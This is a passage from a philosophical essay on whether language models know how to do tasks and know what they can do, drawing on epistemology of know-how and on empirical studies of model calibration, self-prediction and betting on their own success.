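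Like the instructor, a language model may be able to explain things it cannot do, because it learns from a huge amount of text about how people do things. A model may explain a ski stunt very well, but nobody would conclude that it can ski. A good explanation of how to prove a theorem or repair a program is equally weak evidence that the model can do it.

### Ability without know-how

In an example from Katherine Hawley, Susie smokes whenever she tries to annoy Joe, and it always works. But what annoys Joe is her tapping on her cigarette packet while she smokes, which she does without noticing. He does not mind the smoke. Susie is able to annoy Joe without knowing how to annoy him.

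The usual explanation is that she does not annoy him intentionally, because she is wrong about how she does it. Many philosophers on both sides accept that a person knows how to do something if and only if they are able to do it intentionally. Some Ryleans treat this as a complete analysis of know-how. According to Cath, Pavese replies that doing something intentionally requires a true belief about how to do it, so the analysis would still involve belief.

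Susie's case shows that a network could have an ability in Harding and Sharadin's sense and still lack know-how, because their definition does not require any connection between how a system succeeds and how it believes it succeeds.

### Know-how by luck

Cath also presents a case of know-how without knowledge of the relevant fact. Charlie wants to change a light bulb and looks up the instructions in a manual. The manual's author deliberately filled it with false instructions, but in Charlie's copy alone, a computer error at the printer's replaced this entry with text that happens to be accurate. Charlie's belief about how to change a bulb is true only by coincidence, so most philosophers would deny that it is knowledge. But he can now change a light bulb intentionally, and it seems natural to say that he knows how.

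Stanley objects that the same argument would show that knowing where something is isn't knowledge of a fact, when he thinks it obviously is. If a similar coincidence gave Charlie a true belief about where to find a light bulb, people would be just as inclined to say that he knows where to find one. Cath answers that this does not tell us whether to deny that Charlie knows how or to accept that he knows the fact. Some intellectualists take the second option and hold that this kind of knowledge is compatible with more luck than other kinds.

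Most networks probably owe their methods less to luck than Charlie does, since a network usually ends up with a method because it worked during training. A more important question for networks is whether know-how requires belief. Cath has offered counterexamples to this requirement too. If they succeed, a network could know how to do something without having any beliefs about methods.

### Knowing a way, and working it out as one goes

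Some philosophers think that know-how is neither knowledge of a fact nor an ability. John Bengson and Marc Moffett's view, called objectualism, treats it as an attitude to a way of doing something, much as knowing Paris is an attitude to a city. This fits the observation that "she knows how to do it" and "she knows a way to do it" usually seem equivalent. It also makes sense of saying that one person knows better than another how to do something, since people can also know Paris better or worse.

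Pavese raises several grammatical objections to the view that "how to" names a way of doing something. For example, "Mark knows how to do what?" is acceptable English, which suggests that "how to" introduces a question. She also argues that intellectualists can explain degrees of know-how, because someone can know part of an answer, or a better answer than someone else.

Habgood-Coote, in *Knowledge-How, Abilities, and Questions*, combines the two main views. He agrees with intellectualists that know-how relates a person to a question, and with Ryleans that it is an ability. It is the ability to answer the question while acting:

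*S knows how to do A if and only if, for some relevant range of practical situations, S has the capacity to generate detailed answers to the question of how to do A in each of them, in the process of acting.*

Ryle described a mountaineer on difficult ground as walking and, at the same time, teaching himself how to walk there. Habgood-Coote thinks that people who know how to do something usually keep working out what to do next in response to the situation. They can work this out without being able to put it into words. A climber who has learned to scale a difficult wall may be unable to explain her route, or even to work it out, unless the holds are in front of her.

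On this view, someone may know how to do a kind of task before she starts but learn how to do a particular case only as she works. A network that has to estimate its chances before it attempts a task may therefore have little to base the estimate on. It may know how to repair programs, for example, but not yet have any knowledge of how to repair the one it has been given.

### Knowing how one is, or could have been, able

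Boylan argues that people disagree about the pianist and the ski instructor because "knows how" has two readings, and only one entails ability. Suppose Rachmaninov has to choose a programme for a concert tour next month. He has managed to play some of his preludes with his injured hand but has not worked out how to play the concerto. It now seems right to say that he knows how to play only those preludes. If he practises and then plays the concerto with four fingers, we could say that he has relearned how to play it, which would make no sense if he had known how all along on both readings.

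The same ambiguity occurs with other questions. Suppose a stranger asks me at midnight where to buy a newspaper, and every shop I know of is shut. I could truthfully answer "I don't know where to buy one" or "I do know where, but the shops are shut". Boylan explains this by supposing that "where to buy a newspaper" contains an unspoken "can", which means "can, given all the facts" in the first answer and "could, if it weren't midnight" in the second.

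He analyses know-how in the same way:

*S knows how to do A if and only if, for some action B, S knows that S can do A by doing B.*

Boylan distinguishes an indicative reading of "can", which takes all the actual facts into account, from a subjunctive reading, which sets some of them aside, such as an injury. On the indicative reading, knowing how to do something entails being able to do it, because people can know only what is true. If Rachmaninov knows that he can play the concerto by moving his fingers in a certain way, then he can play it. His hand is injured and he cannot play it, so on this reading he does not know how. On the subjunctive reading he does know how, because he knows how he could play it if his hand were uninjured.

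The subjunctive reading can set aside facts about the person's body and surroundings, but not facts about what she knows. This is why the beginner at the pool does not know how to swim on either reading. She cannot swim, and still could not if we set aside some physical limitation, because she does not know enough about swimming. Boylan therefore thinks that intellectualists do not need practical modes of presentation.

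His analysis also explains why it can be unclear whether someone knows how. Carol, who hits the dartboard half the time, is a borderline case of ability, and Boylan thinks she is also a borderline case of know-how. If she lost her hands, she would clearly be unable to hit the board. But on the subjunctive reading, it would still be unclear whether she knows how, because it was unclear whether she had the ability before.

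Boylan uses the same grammar against Ryleans. Suppose they agree that know-how relates a person to a question, but claim that "knows" in such sentences means that the person has the ability. Then "John knows how he himself is able to play the piano" should have a reading on which it is true merely because John can play, even if he knows nothing about how he does it. It has no such reading. This is a serious problem for Ryleans who accept Boylan's grammar, though they can reject that grammar. Boylan also acknowledges that intellectualists still have to explain apparent cases of know-how without belief.

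### Does know-how include knowledge of one's own abilities?

If Boylan's analysis is correct, and if networks can have knowledge at all, there is a short argument from know-how to self-knowledge:

1. A network knows how to do a task, in the sense that entails being able to do it.
2. Knowing how to do a task, in this sense, is knowing of some method that one is able to do the task by that method.
3. Therefore, the network knows of some method that it is able to do the task by that method.

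The conclusion is a claim about what the network knows about its own abilities. The network doesn't also need to look inward or review its past successes.

A Rylean rejects premise 2. She can agree that the network knows how to do the task and that this entails being able to do it, but deny that either involves knowing a fact. On her view, a toddler who has learned to walk knows how to walk, whether or not he has any belief about what he can do. Objectualists also reject premise 2, because they think knowing a way of doing something is different from knowing a fact about it. Habgood-Coote rejects it too, since the capacity to generate answers may exist before any of the answers do. Even Stanley and Williamson's original analysis does not support the premise. They allow that w can be a way for someone to do something she is unable to do, so knowing that w is a way for her to do it need not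 involve knowing that she is able to.

The argument also leads to an awkward choice in cases like the earlier model that nearly always solves a task but puts its chance of success at 20% whenever someone asks. Anyone who accepts premise 2 has to say either that the model does not know how to do the task or that it knows it can do it but does not express this knowledge in its estimate. The first option is hard to believe if the model solves many versions of the task by a sensible method. The second is more plausible, because people can be like this too. A nervous pianist may insist that she will never get through a piece she plays perfectly every day. But on the second option, a model's stated confidence is not a reliable test for the knowledge that the argument attributes to it.

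Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that a network knows it can do the tasks it knows how to do, and implies nothing about the tasks it cannot do. Qwen3.5-9B could know, for each task it can do, that it can do it, and still overestimate its chances on the websocket task as badly as it did.

### What to look for in a network

These theories lead to different investigations. The table shows what would count as know-how in a network under each theory, and what evidence would be relevant.

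| View | Know-how in a network | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rylean | Reliable success that adapts to circumstances | Performance on many varied versions of the task, including recovery from mistakes |
| Stanley and Williamson's, with Pavese's programs | A representation of a method, in steps that the network can carry out | Internal states that represent these steps and guide the network through them |
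| Boylan's | Knowledge that it can do the task by some method | A state that represents the method as one that this network is able to use |
| Objectualist | A grasp of a method, but not of any fact about it | Use of the method in new settings, and recognition of it in others' work |
| Habgood-Coote's | A capacity to work out what to do while doing it | Information about the next step that appears during the work and fits the case at hand |

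A network may not contain anything like a written rule, so it is not obvious what "representing a method" would mean. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, offers an answer using the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is written in its code or in a database it uses. It merely conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule, whatever produces them. It has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is not written anywhere but describes a structure inside the system that causes the outputs.

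Suppose a network answers "Paris" to many differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. It may have memorised each answer separately, or one internal component may be responsible for all of them. It would have tacit knowledge only in the second case. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by changing something inside the network. If the network memorised the answers separately, altering one will leave the others unchanged. If the answers share a component, altering that component should change every answer about the Eiffel Tower but not answers about other buildings.

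Davies thought neural networks could not have tacit knowledge. A network represents the word "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he saw no common property that could send both phrases to the same component. Budding replies that language models give similar meanings similar lists of numbers, and that this similarity is enough. Her main evidence comes from researchers who edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to most paraphrases and had little effect on unrelated facts. She calls this evidence preliminary. The edits did not always carry over, and later researchers found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, so it is doubtful that the first team had found where the fact was stored. Budding also leaves open whether tacit knowledge involves belief.

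Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Two paths ran in parallel inside the model. One estimated the total at about 92, and the other determined that the last digit was 5. Combined, they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

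Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but developed its own way of doing arithmetic during training. The researchers caution that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what they see may come from their tools rather than the model.

The component that deals with numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active outside explicit sums, such as when the model fills in the year of an article in volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the component for two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed to 1998. This is the kind of evidence that Budding asks for. It suggests that the model has tacit knowledge of a small rule of arithmetic, not just a memorised list of sums.

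A Rylean would say that the model knows how to add if it adds reliably, even though it explains its method wrongly. Boylan makes a similar point about people. If the champion skier Jean-Claude Killy had been terrible at explaining how he skied, he would still have known how to ski. Like the model, Susie was wrong about her method when she annoyed Joe, but her tapping annoyed him by accident, whereas training shaped the model's two paths to produce correct sums.

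It is harder to say whether the model meets Pavese's standard. The two paths break addition down into operations that the network can carry out, but a system can carry out a series of steps without representing them, as a river does on its way to the sea. We can inspect an ordinary computer's stored program separately from the processor that runs it, whereas a neural network's weights serve as both program and processor. Evidence that the network follows a method is therefore not yet evidence that it represents the method.

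On Boylan's analysis, the model may know how to add even though its explanation is wrong, because know-how requires knowing that one can do a thing by some method, not knowing how one did it on a particular occasion. If the model can follow the schoolbook method when it writes out its working, "I can add these numbers by carrying the 1" is true, even though it added them differently this time. Researchers should therefore ask different questions to learn what a model can do than to learn how it produced an answer.

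Tacit knowledge of how to add is also different from tacit knowledge that one can add. The component for 6 and 9 carries information about numbers, not about the model. To show that a model has tacit knowledge of an ability, researchers would need to find a component that carries information about the model's own chances of success. Altering that component should change the model's estimates of those chances, and perhaps which tasks it takes on, without changing how well it adds.

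## Knowing that one can: beliefs about one's own abilities

If a network knows that it can add, it has a true belief about itself, and the belief is not true just by luck. This is the most literal reading of the claim that a model knows what it can do. It differs from knowing a method for the task, because someone can know that she has a way of doing something without knowing which way it is.

### A safe with an unknown combination

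Suppose you are standing in front of a locked safe with a three-digit combination that nobody has told you. You know that some combination opens it, but there is no combination that you know opens it. Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies knowledge, expresses this difference through the order of two symbols. K means "you know that", and ∃s means "there is a combination s such that":

- K∃s Opens(s): you know that there is a combination that opens the safe.
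- ∃s K Opens(s): there is a particular combination that you know opens the safe.

Jaakko Hintikka, who founded the field, proposed that someone knows something when it is true in every situation her information leaves open. Your information leaves open 1,000 situations, one for each combination the owner may have set. Some combination opens the safe in each of them, so the first formula is true. But any given combination, such as 471, works in only one of them, so the second is false. The second formula implies the first, but not the reverse. Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, gives Hintikka's own example, the difference between knowing that someone committed a murder and knowing who did.

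Hintikka pointed out that the second formula is not always true when you can describe the right combination. You may know that "the combination the owner set" opens the safe but not know which combination that is, so you cannot dial it. To know how to open the safe, you have to think of the combination in a way you can act on, which is close to what Stanley and Williamson meant by a practical mode of presentation.

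In *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015), Wang defines a person as knowing how to reach a goal when one sequence of actions always reaches it, whichever of the possible situations the person is in. Suppose a symptom has two possible causes, each with its own treatment, and the wrong treatment could kill the patient. Some treatment would work, but a doctor who can't tell which cause is present doesn't know how to cure the patient, because no single treatment is right in both cases. By contrast, someone lost on one floor of a building may still know how to reach safety, if going right and then up leads there from every place he could be.

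By this definition, you may know how to open the safe after all, because trying every combination from 000 to 999 works in all 1,000 situations. At five seconds per attempt, this takes about 83 minutes at most. But if the safe locks permanently after three wrong attempts, your chance of opening it is 0.3%. A network that can check its programs against automatic tests can similarly keep trying, while one that has to submit a single program is closer to the case where the safe locks.

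For a network that outputs text, the K∃ formula needs a restriction. Almost any programming task has some text that would solve it, and a network that knew this would not thereby know anything about itself. The formula has to be limited to methods that the network would find and carry out if it tried. Let M be the set of those methods. What a user wants to find out by asking "Can you do this?" is then whether

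∃s (s is in M, and s solves the task)

A model can know that it is able to do a task before it has any plan for doing it. For example, its prompt might say that its developer tested it on 500 similar tasks and it solved nearly all of them. A model can also know that a method works without knowing whether it can carry out that method, like a ski instructor who can describe a stunt but does not know whether he could do it himself. Know-how in Boylan's sense requires knowing, of a particular method, that one can do the task by that method. Someone who has this know-how can infer that she is able to do the task, but someone who lacks it could also know that she is able to do the task.

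### How people know what they can do

Philosophers have only recently asked how people know what they are able to do. Vetter (2024), in *Abilities and the Epistemology of Ordinary Modality*, calls this "ability knowledge" and argues that the main theories of how we know what is possible do not account for it. Mandelkern (2024), in *Ability and epistemology*, summarises her arguments and responds to them. He finds the topic puzzling because nobody can observe a possibility that never happens. Yet he is certain he cannot run a four-minute mile, and young children already know a lot about what they can do.

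One theory is that we perceive what we can do. People see a tree as climbable and a mug as within reach, and psychologists call such opportunities affordances. Vetter objects that affordances depend on particular objects and situations, so they cannot explain how we know that we can sing or count. She also thinks the theory has the order wrong, since a tree looks climbable to me partly because I already know how well I climb. Mandelkern suggests that we might perceive that a tree is climbable in general, without perceiving that we could climb it ourselves.

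Another theory, based on Timothy Williamson's work, is that we learn what we can do by imagining that we try and working out what would happen. Vetter objects using Lehrer's example of a man with an aversion to red sweets, who would take one if he chose to but cannot choose to. She argues that to avoid mistakes about such cases, we would first have to know what we are able to try, which is already knowledge of our abilities. She adds that children understand talk about abilities before they can reason explicitly about what would have happened in other circumstances. Mandelkern replies that knowledge of a few basic abilities might come first, and that children may learn to reason about "what if I did this?" before they can reason about other hypothetical cases.

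A third theory holds that if something has happened, it must be possible, and we can expect similar things to be possible too. Vetter replies that possibility is not enough for ability. In *An Agency-Based Epistemology of Modality*, she quotes Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. He lacks the ability because he has no control over where his darts go, and we cannot infer control from a single throw. Mandelkern asks why we could not generalise from many throws instead.

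Vetter's own account relies on repeated success, but she thinks repetition alone is not enough. Someone who blushes often, or who keeps winning lotteries, does not learn from this that she is able to blush or to win. Such people lack a sense of agency, the feeling that one is starting an action, guiding it and putting effort into it. When a doctor taps your knee, your leg kicks, and you can make the same movement yourself, but only the second kick feels like something you are doing. We can also experience an inability, as when you try to lift a mug that somebody has glued to the table. Because practice brings both success and the feeling of control, Vetter thinks people usually learn that they have an ability while acquiring it.

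Mandelkern finds this somewhat circular, like answering the question of how we know about the external world by saying that we experience it. He also suspects that Vetter is relying on the conditional analysis of ability, which she rejects. Trying and succeeding many times seems to be good evidence of an ability only if having the ability means, roughly, that one would succeed if one tried. The second objection doesn't prevent us from applying her account to networks if we use Harding and Sharadin's definition of ability, which is a conditional of this kind.

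His last objection is more serious. He knows that he could make rude noises with his mouth during a colloquium talk, and that he could not run a four-minute mile. He does not seem to have learned either from repeated success. Vetter could answer that we extend what we learn from our own actions by ordinary reasoning, and that we also learn what things can do from other people. A man whose best time for a mile is eight minutes can infer that he could not run it in four without having to try. But that answer would mean that much of what adults know about their abilities rests on ordinary evidence, and that the sense of agency is only where such knowledge begins.

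A baby who has never done anything intentionally has no intentional successes from which to learn what she can do. *Knowing what you can do* (2026) proposes that the first evidence comes from unintentional behaviour such as exploration. For example, a baby who waves her arms aimlessly and hits a hanging toy learns something she can later use on purpose.

### What a network has to go on

A network might learn about its abilities from people's reports. Its training text contains many statements about what language models can and cannot do. Most of these are about earlier models, because people can seldom write about a model's performance before it exists. The developer can also test the model and put the results in its prompt or fine-tuning data, much as a coach tells an athlete her times. If models can have knowledge at all, there is no obvious reason why they could not gain it this way.

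Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, looks more like Vetter's account because it involves exploration followed by repeated success. A network attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. But the network does not normally receive the score as input, so it can acquire an ability without getting any information that it has succeeded. A person who gets better at something usually notices the improvement, but a network learns to notice only if that helps to raise the score or if the developer trains for it separately.

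A record of the model's previous attempts in the prompt is a more direct source. If it shows that the model succeeded at eight of ten similar tasks, a traditional rule for estimating the chance of another success is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 9/12, or 75%. Anyone else with the record could make the same estimate, but the model's estimate can still be knowledge, just as a runner who reads her time off a stopwatch knows how fast she can run even though spectators can read it too.

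However, a model's estimates may change little in response to such a record, as Claude Sonnet 3.5's did in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. The record can also be misleading. If the prompts for those ten tasks accidentally included the answers, the eight successes are no better evidence of the model's ability than a series of lottery wins would be. A person's sense of agency helps her distinguish successes she controlled from ones that merely happened. A network would need some other way to distinguish them, such as checking how it reached each answer.

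A network might judge whether it can do a task by imagining an attempt. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) point out in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* that a language model cannot run itself on another prompt to see what it would output, so it has to estimate the output. If the task is only to produce text, a model that imagines its attempt in full detail has already made the attempt. If the task requires a terminal, the model also has to imagine how the terminal would respond, and it may get this wrong.

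The remaining possibility is that a network judges from the task's description, much as a person sees that a tree is climbable. Vetter's objection applies here too, because the description covers the task but not who is attempting it. This may be why Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 made the same estimate for the websocket task.

### Beliefs copied from text about older models

Suppose a model outputs "I can summarise a news article" because its training text described earlier models as able to do this. The statement is true, but the model may not know it.

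A traveller reads in last year's timetable that her train leaves at 9:14, and this year's train also leaves at 9:14. If the railway rarely changes its times, it seems right to say that she knows when the train leaves. But if the railway draws up a new timetable every year and the time stayed the same by coincidence, her belief is true but isn't knowledge. Successive language models have generally kept the ability to summarise articles, so a model that believes it can summarise them because earlier models could is more like the traveller in the first case.

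A stricter test for knowledge requires a belief to be what philosophers call "sensitive", meaning that the person would not hold it if it were false. The model's belief fails this test, because the model would have read the same text and produced the same sentence even if it could not summarise anything. The traveller's belief also fails, even when the railway rarely changes its times, because she would still expect the train at 9:14 if it had moved to 9:20 this year. The test therefore seems too strict for knowledge in general, although sensitivity is what a user needs when the model's abilities might be unusual.

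Copied beliefs about inabilities are less trustworthy, because newer models can usually do more than older ones. A statement that language models cannot multiply long numbers may have been true when it was written but false of the model that learns from it. Conversely, a small model that learns from text about the largest models may learn a description of abilities it lacks.

A description can also go out of date, even if it described the right model to begin with. Suppose a developer tests a network on long multiplication, finds that it gets 10% of the answers right, and trains it to output "No" when someone asks whether it can do this reliably. The developer then trains it twice more on data that never mentions its abilities. The first round teaches it arithmetic, and the second happens to damage what it learned.

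| Stage | Success rate | Answer to "Can you do this reliably?" | Is the answer true? | Does the network know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer's test | 10% | No | Yes | Arguably, from the developer |
| After training on arithmetic | 95% | No | No | No |
| After training that damages its arithmetic | 10% | No | Yes | No, because the answer is true only by luck |

The internal state that produces the answer could be identical at all three stages, so we could not tell whether the network knows by examining that state alone, or by checking once whether its answer is correct. We would also have to know where the answer came from, or whether it changes when the ability changes.

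### Tests that simply ask

The simplest way to test whether a model knows its abilities is to ask it what it can do and then check. In a well-known early example, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that their answers were true. The larger models' estimates were fairly well calibrated when the questions were in a suitable format.

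Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. This gave the models feedback about their own successes, which ordinary training does not do directly. The predictions were good on questions similar to those used in training, but less well calibrated on other kinds. The predicted chance of success rose when the researchers added a relevant document to the prompt, as it should if the predictions track what the model can do under current conditions.

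Ezra and colleagues tested 15 later models without any special training. In one experiment, they gave each model groups of four exam questions and asked it to sort each group from easiest to hardest for itself. They then had it answer each question separately. Questions it got right counted as easier than questions it got wrong. Among those it got right, and among those it got wrong, questions with shorter answers counted as easier. The score was the percentage of pairs the model ordered correctly, so guessing would score 50%. Larger models scored around 70% and smaller ones around 60%. Models that reason before answering were no better at sorting than models that don't (68.3% compared with 68.7%), even though they answered more questions correctly.

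These scores are weaker evidence about ability than they seem, because for the reasoning models the experiment mainly tested whether they could predict how much they would write. These models answered 88.2% of the questions correctly, so the chance that a model got exactly one question right in a random pair is about 2 × 0.882 × 0.118, or 21%. The order of the other 79% of pairs depended only on the length of the answers.

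In another experiment, Ezra and colleagues asked models to predict whether they would answer or refuse about 1,000 requests, some of them harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its own behaviour correctly only 32% of the time. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then answering. One would expect this if their predictions came from a general description of how cautious language models are, but the researchers did not investigate the cause.

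They also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, give the correct answer, and explain why it would fail. Nearly all the models wrote questions that they then answered correctly. A small Llama model chose "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might pick Berlin because of errors in its training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the exact value of the gravitational constant, saying that this required recalling a very precise number. Both explanations describe real weaknesses of language models, but these models did not show them on these questions.

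Writing a question that one would fail, and supplying its correct answer, is harder than it looks, because a model that can supply the answer will often be able to give it again later. Ezra and colleagues suggest a way around this: multiply two prime numbers and ask for digits of the factors, since multiplying is much easier than factoring. No model did this or anything similar, but the models may still have known that they had limits. It is easy to know that there are questions one would fail (K∃), but producing one on request requires knowing of a particular question that one would fail it (∃K).

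A fairer test is to give the model a task and ask how good it is at tasks like that. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, using 31 datasets on subjects such as income, diabetes and flight delays. For each row, a model estimated the probability of an outcome, such as a flight being late. The researchers measured how well these estimates separated rows where the outcome occurred from rows where it did not. Separately, they gave the model a description of the dataset and asked it to rate its own skill, either on a numerical scale or by predicting its score.

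For GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, these ratings barely helped predict which datasets the model would do well on. GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat informative. For all four models, a better predictor was how widely their estimates varied from row to row. If a model gave nearly every flight the same chance of being late, it usually did badly. For GPT-4o, this spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in its scores across datasets, although there were large exceptions. Calculating the spread does not require knowing any of the correct answers.

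The models' own outputs therefore contained information about their skill that their ratings mostly did not reflect. This fits Vetter's view that we learn what we can do by doing it. A model that could look back at a thousand of its own estimates would have better evidence than the description gave it. But an outside observer could use the same evidence, so it would not give the model special insight into itself.

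Ren and colleagues also had the models predict other columns of the same datasets. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in performance was between datasets, and the rest was between columns within a dataset. A belief such as "I am good at predicting things about patients" would therefore often be wrong about the particular thing a user wanted to predict. Some of this variation arises because certain columns are hard for anyone to predict. When the researchers compared GPT-4o-mini with a conventional program trained on the correct answers, the share between datasets rose to 53%. The model seems to have stronger and weaker subjects, but knowing them is not enough to predict whether it will succeed at a given task.

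Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, asked about individual questions instead. They gave 18 models 453 very difficult questions, mostly in science and mathematics. In a separate conversation, they showed the model the same question and asked whether it could answer it correctly, yes or no. The separation prevents the model from basing its reply on the answer it gave earlier, but a model that reasons privately could still solve the question again before saying yes. The score is

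(right answers with "yes" + wrong answers with "no") / all answers

Choosing yes or no by flipping a coin would score about 50%, whatever the model's accuracy, although the paper lists a random baseline of 20.2%. On difficult questions, always saying no also scores higher than always saying yes, though neither strategy requires the model to know anything about a particular question. A model that gets 30% of the questions right would score 70% by always saying no and 30% by always saying yes.

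Li and colleagues also chose 15 of the questions for people to answer. On these, o4-mini scored highest of the models, at 62.7%, and Claude 3 Haiku scored lowest, at 29.3%. Twelve of the 18 models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Saying yes too often to difficult questions would produce scores like these. But 15 questions are too few to rank the models, and the newest models in the study date from August 2025. More recent models can also be overconfident, as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was about its geometry conjectures.

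People did much better. Among engineers, doctoral students and high-school students, even the weakest group scored 50.6% higher than the median model on "self-awareness", the category that includes this task. Some of that gap arises because Li and colleagues assumed that people would always recognise their own writing and gave them a fixed score of 100% for it. People may also have found it easier than models did to judge whether they could answer the questions. A high-school student can see at once that she cannot answer a graduate-level physics question, but a model trained on a great deal of graduate-level physics has to make a much finer judgement.

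### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

All of these tests assume that a model's answer reveals what it knows. In 1966, the philosopher Colin Radford described a man for whom this assumption would fail. Jean, a French Canadian, insists that he knows no English history. When a friend quizzes him, he thinks he is guessing, but he gets several dates right, including the death of Elizabeth I in 1603. He had learned the dates at school but forgotten doing so. Radford concluded that Jean knows the dates without believing the answers he gives. His critics reply either that Jean does believe them at some level, or that he does not know them because he has no reason to trust his answers.

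Even if Radford is right that Jean knows when Elizabeth died, Jean does not know that he can say when. If his friend had asked him beforehand whether he could answer the question, he would have said no. The AwarenessBench task would rightly count that answer as a mistake, because it tests knowledge of one's abilities. Likewise, a model that nearly always solves a task but puts its chance of success at 20% may know how to do the task, but it does not know that it can.

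To extend the example to knowledge of one's abilities, suppose that before each question, Jean's friend makes him say whether he will get it right. Jean protests that he has no idea, but he picks yes or no and is correct nine times out of ten. If he can know dates without believing his answers, he can presumably also know that he is able to answer a question without believing that he is. A network could similarly always output "No" when someone asks whether it can do a task, but give "Yes" a probability of 2% for tasks it will solve and 1% for tasks it will fail. Its answers would be useless, but anyone who could see the probabilities could separate the two kinds of task perfectly.

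This network probably does not believe it can do the tasks it will solve. Someone who believes she can swim across a river will consider this when planning a route and say so if a friend asks, but the difference between 1% and 2% may not affect anything else the network does. If knowing that one can do something requires believing it, the network does not know, even though it contains accurate information about its abilities. The same goes for Jean, unless his picks influence what he does. His friend could find out by offering him a bet on each question and letting him decline.

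## Knowing one's limits by acting within them

Suppose Jean's friend pays him a dollar for each date he gets right, charges him a dollar for each one he gets wrong, and lets him pass on any question. Jean still insists that he is guessing, but he bets on nearly all the questions he can answer and passes on nearly all the others. If the friend only wants to know which of Jean's answers to rely on, these bets are as useful as a sincere and accurate list of the dates he knows.

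On what can be called the dispositional reading, a system knows what it can do if, over a range of tasks and stakes, it attempts, declines, asks for help and spends effort as its real abilities warrant. What they warrant depends on what the system could gain or lose. Suppose success earns G, failure costs L, and declining costs nothing. With a chance p of success, an attempt is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, so it pays to try when

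p > L / (G + L)

If a system earns a dollar for success, it should attempt a task only when its chance of success is above 50% if failure costs a dollar, or above 90% if failure costs nine. With a 70% chance, it should attempt the task in the first case and decline it in the second. Even in the first case, it should pay 20 cents for a helper who always succeeds, because it would earn an average of 40 cents working alone and 80 cents with help, after paying for it. If no helper is available, it should pay 10 cents for an extra check that raises its chance from 70% to 80%, because that adds 20 cents to its average earnings. On a task that it does correctly 99% of the time, the same check could add at most 2 cents, which is less than it costs.

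The range of stakes matters because even a very simple device can stay within its limits at one fixed setting. A household fuse, for example, melts at the same current whether the circuit supplies a lamp or a hospital ventilator.

This definition doesn't require the system to describe itself, or even to have a concept of itself. Psychologists test animals for similar knowledge by giving them memory or perception tasks of varying difficulty and letting them opt out of some. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapts this method to language models because he distrusts what they say about themselves. The models have learned from human writing, some of it introspective, so they could describe themselves convincingly without introspecting.

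### Nine contracts

In the first of three experiments, Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt every task. The models had no choices to make, but the prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling the tasks apart. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, but several of them told the tasks apart better than most of the Claude models did.

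The second experiment used the contracts described earlier, on which a model wins or loses a dollar. Barkan and colleagues found 271 tasks that all their models solved and 193 that all of them failed. They listed all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks and filled each place with a random task of the right kind. A model saw the nine contracts one at a time and stated its chance of success on each before accepting or declining. The results of the contracts it accepted stayed in its prompt for the rest of the sequence.

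Let a be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts, and b the share of unsolvable ones. Since half of the contracts are solvable, its average profit per offer is

½a − ½b

A model that accepts every offer has a = b = 1 and earns nothing, because its gains and losses cancel. Declining every offer or flipping a coin also earns nothing. With perfect foresight, a is 1 and b is 0, so the model earns 50 cents per offer, or $4.50 over nine contracts. Both this model and the coin-flipper accept half of the offers, so an acceptance rate of one half is not evidence of knowledge on its own.

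Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its estimates did. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half of the offers and its profits had risen, but its estimates separated solvable from unsolvable contracts no better than before. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, whereas Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than all the Sonnets.

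A model can increase its profits by becoming choosier, without improving its discrimination. The inflated model described earlier, which gives 95% to every task it will solve and 85% to every task it will fail, would earn nothing if it accepted every contract above 50%. If it accepted only those above 90%, it would earn the full 50 cents per offer with the same estimates. At that threshold, the version with two errors would earn 30 cents, because it would accept four of its five solvable tasks and one of the five unsolvable ones. Barkan and colleagues attribute most of the Sonnet models' gains to the models becoming choosier.

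### Were the choices rational?

To test whether the models' choices matched their stated estimates, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by how much money the model had won or lost so far. Within each group, they looked for a cut-off estimate above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

They then used the cut-offs to work out how much each model seemed to value money. At its cut-off c, a rational model with w dollars should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

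c·u(w + 1) + (1 − c)·u(w − 1) = u(w)

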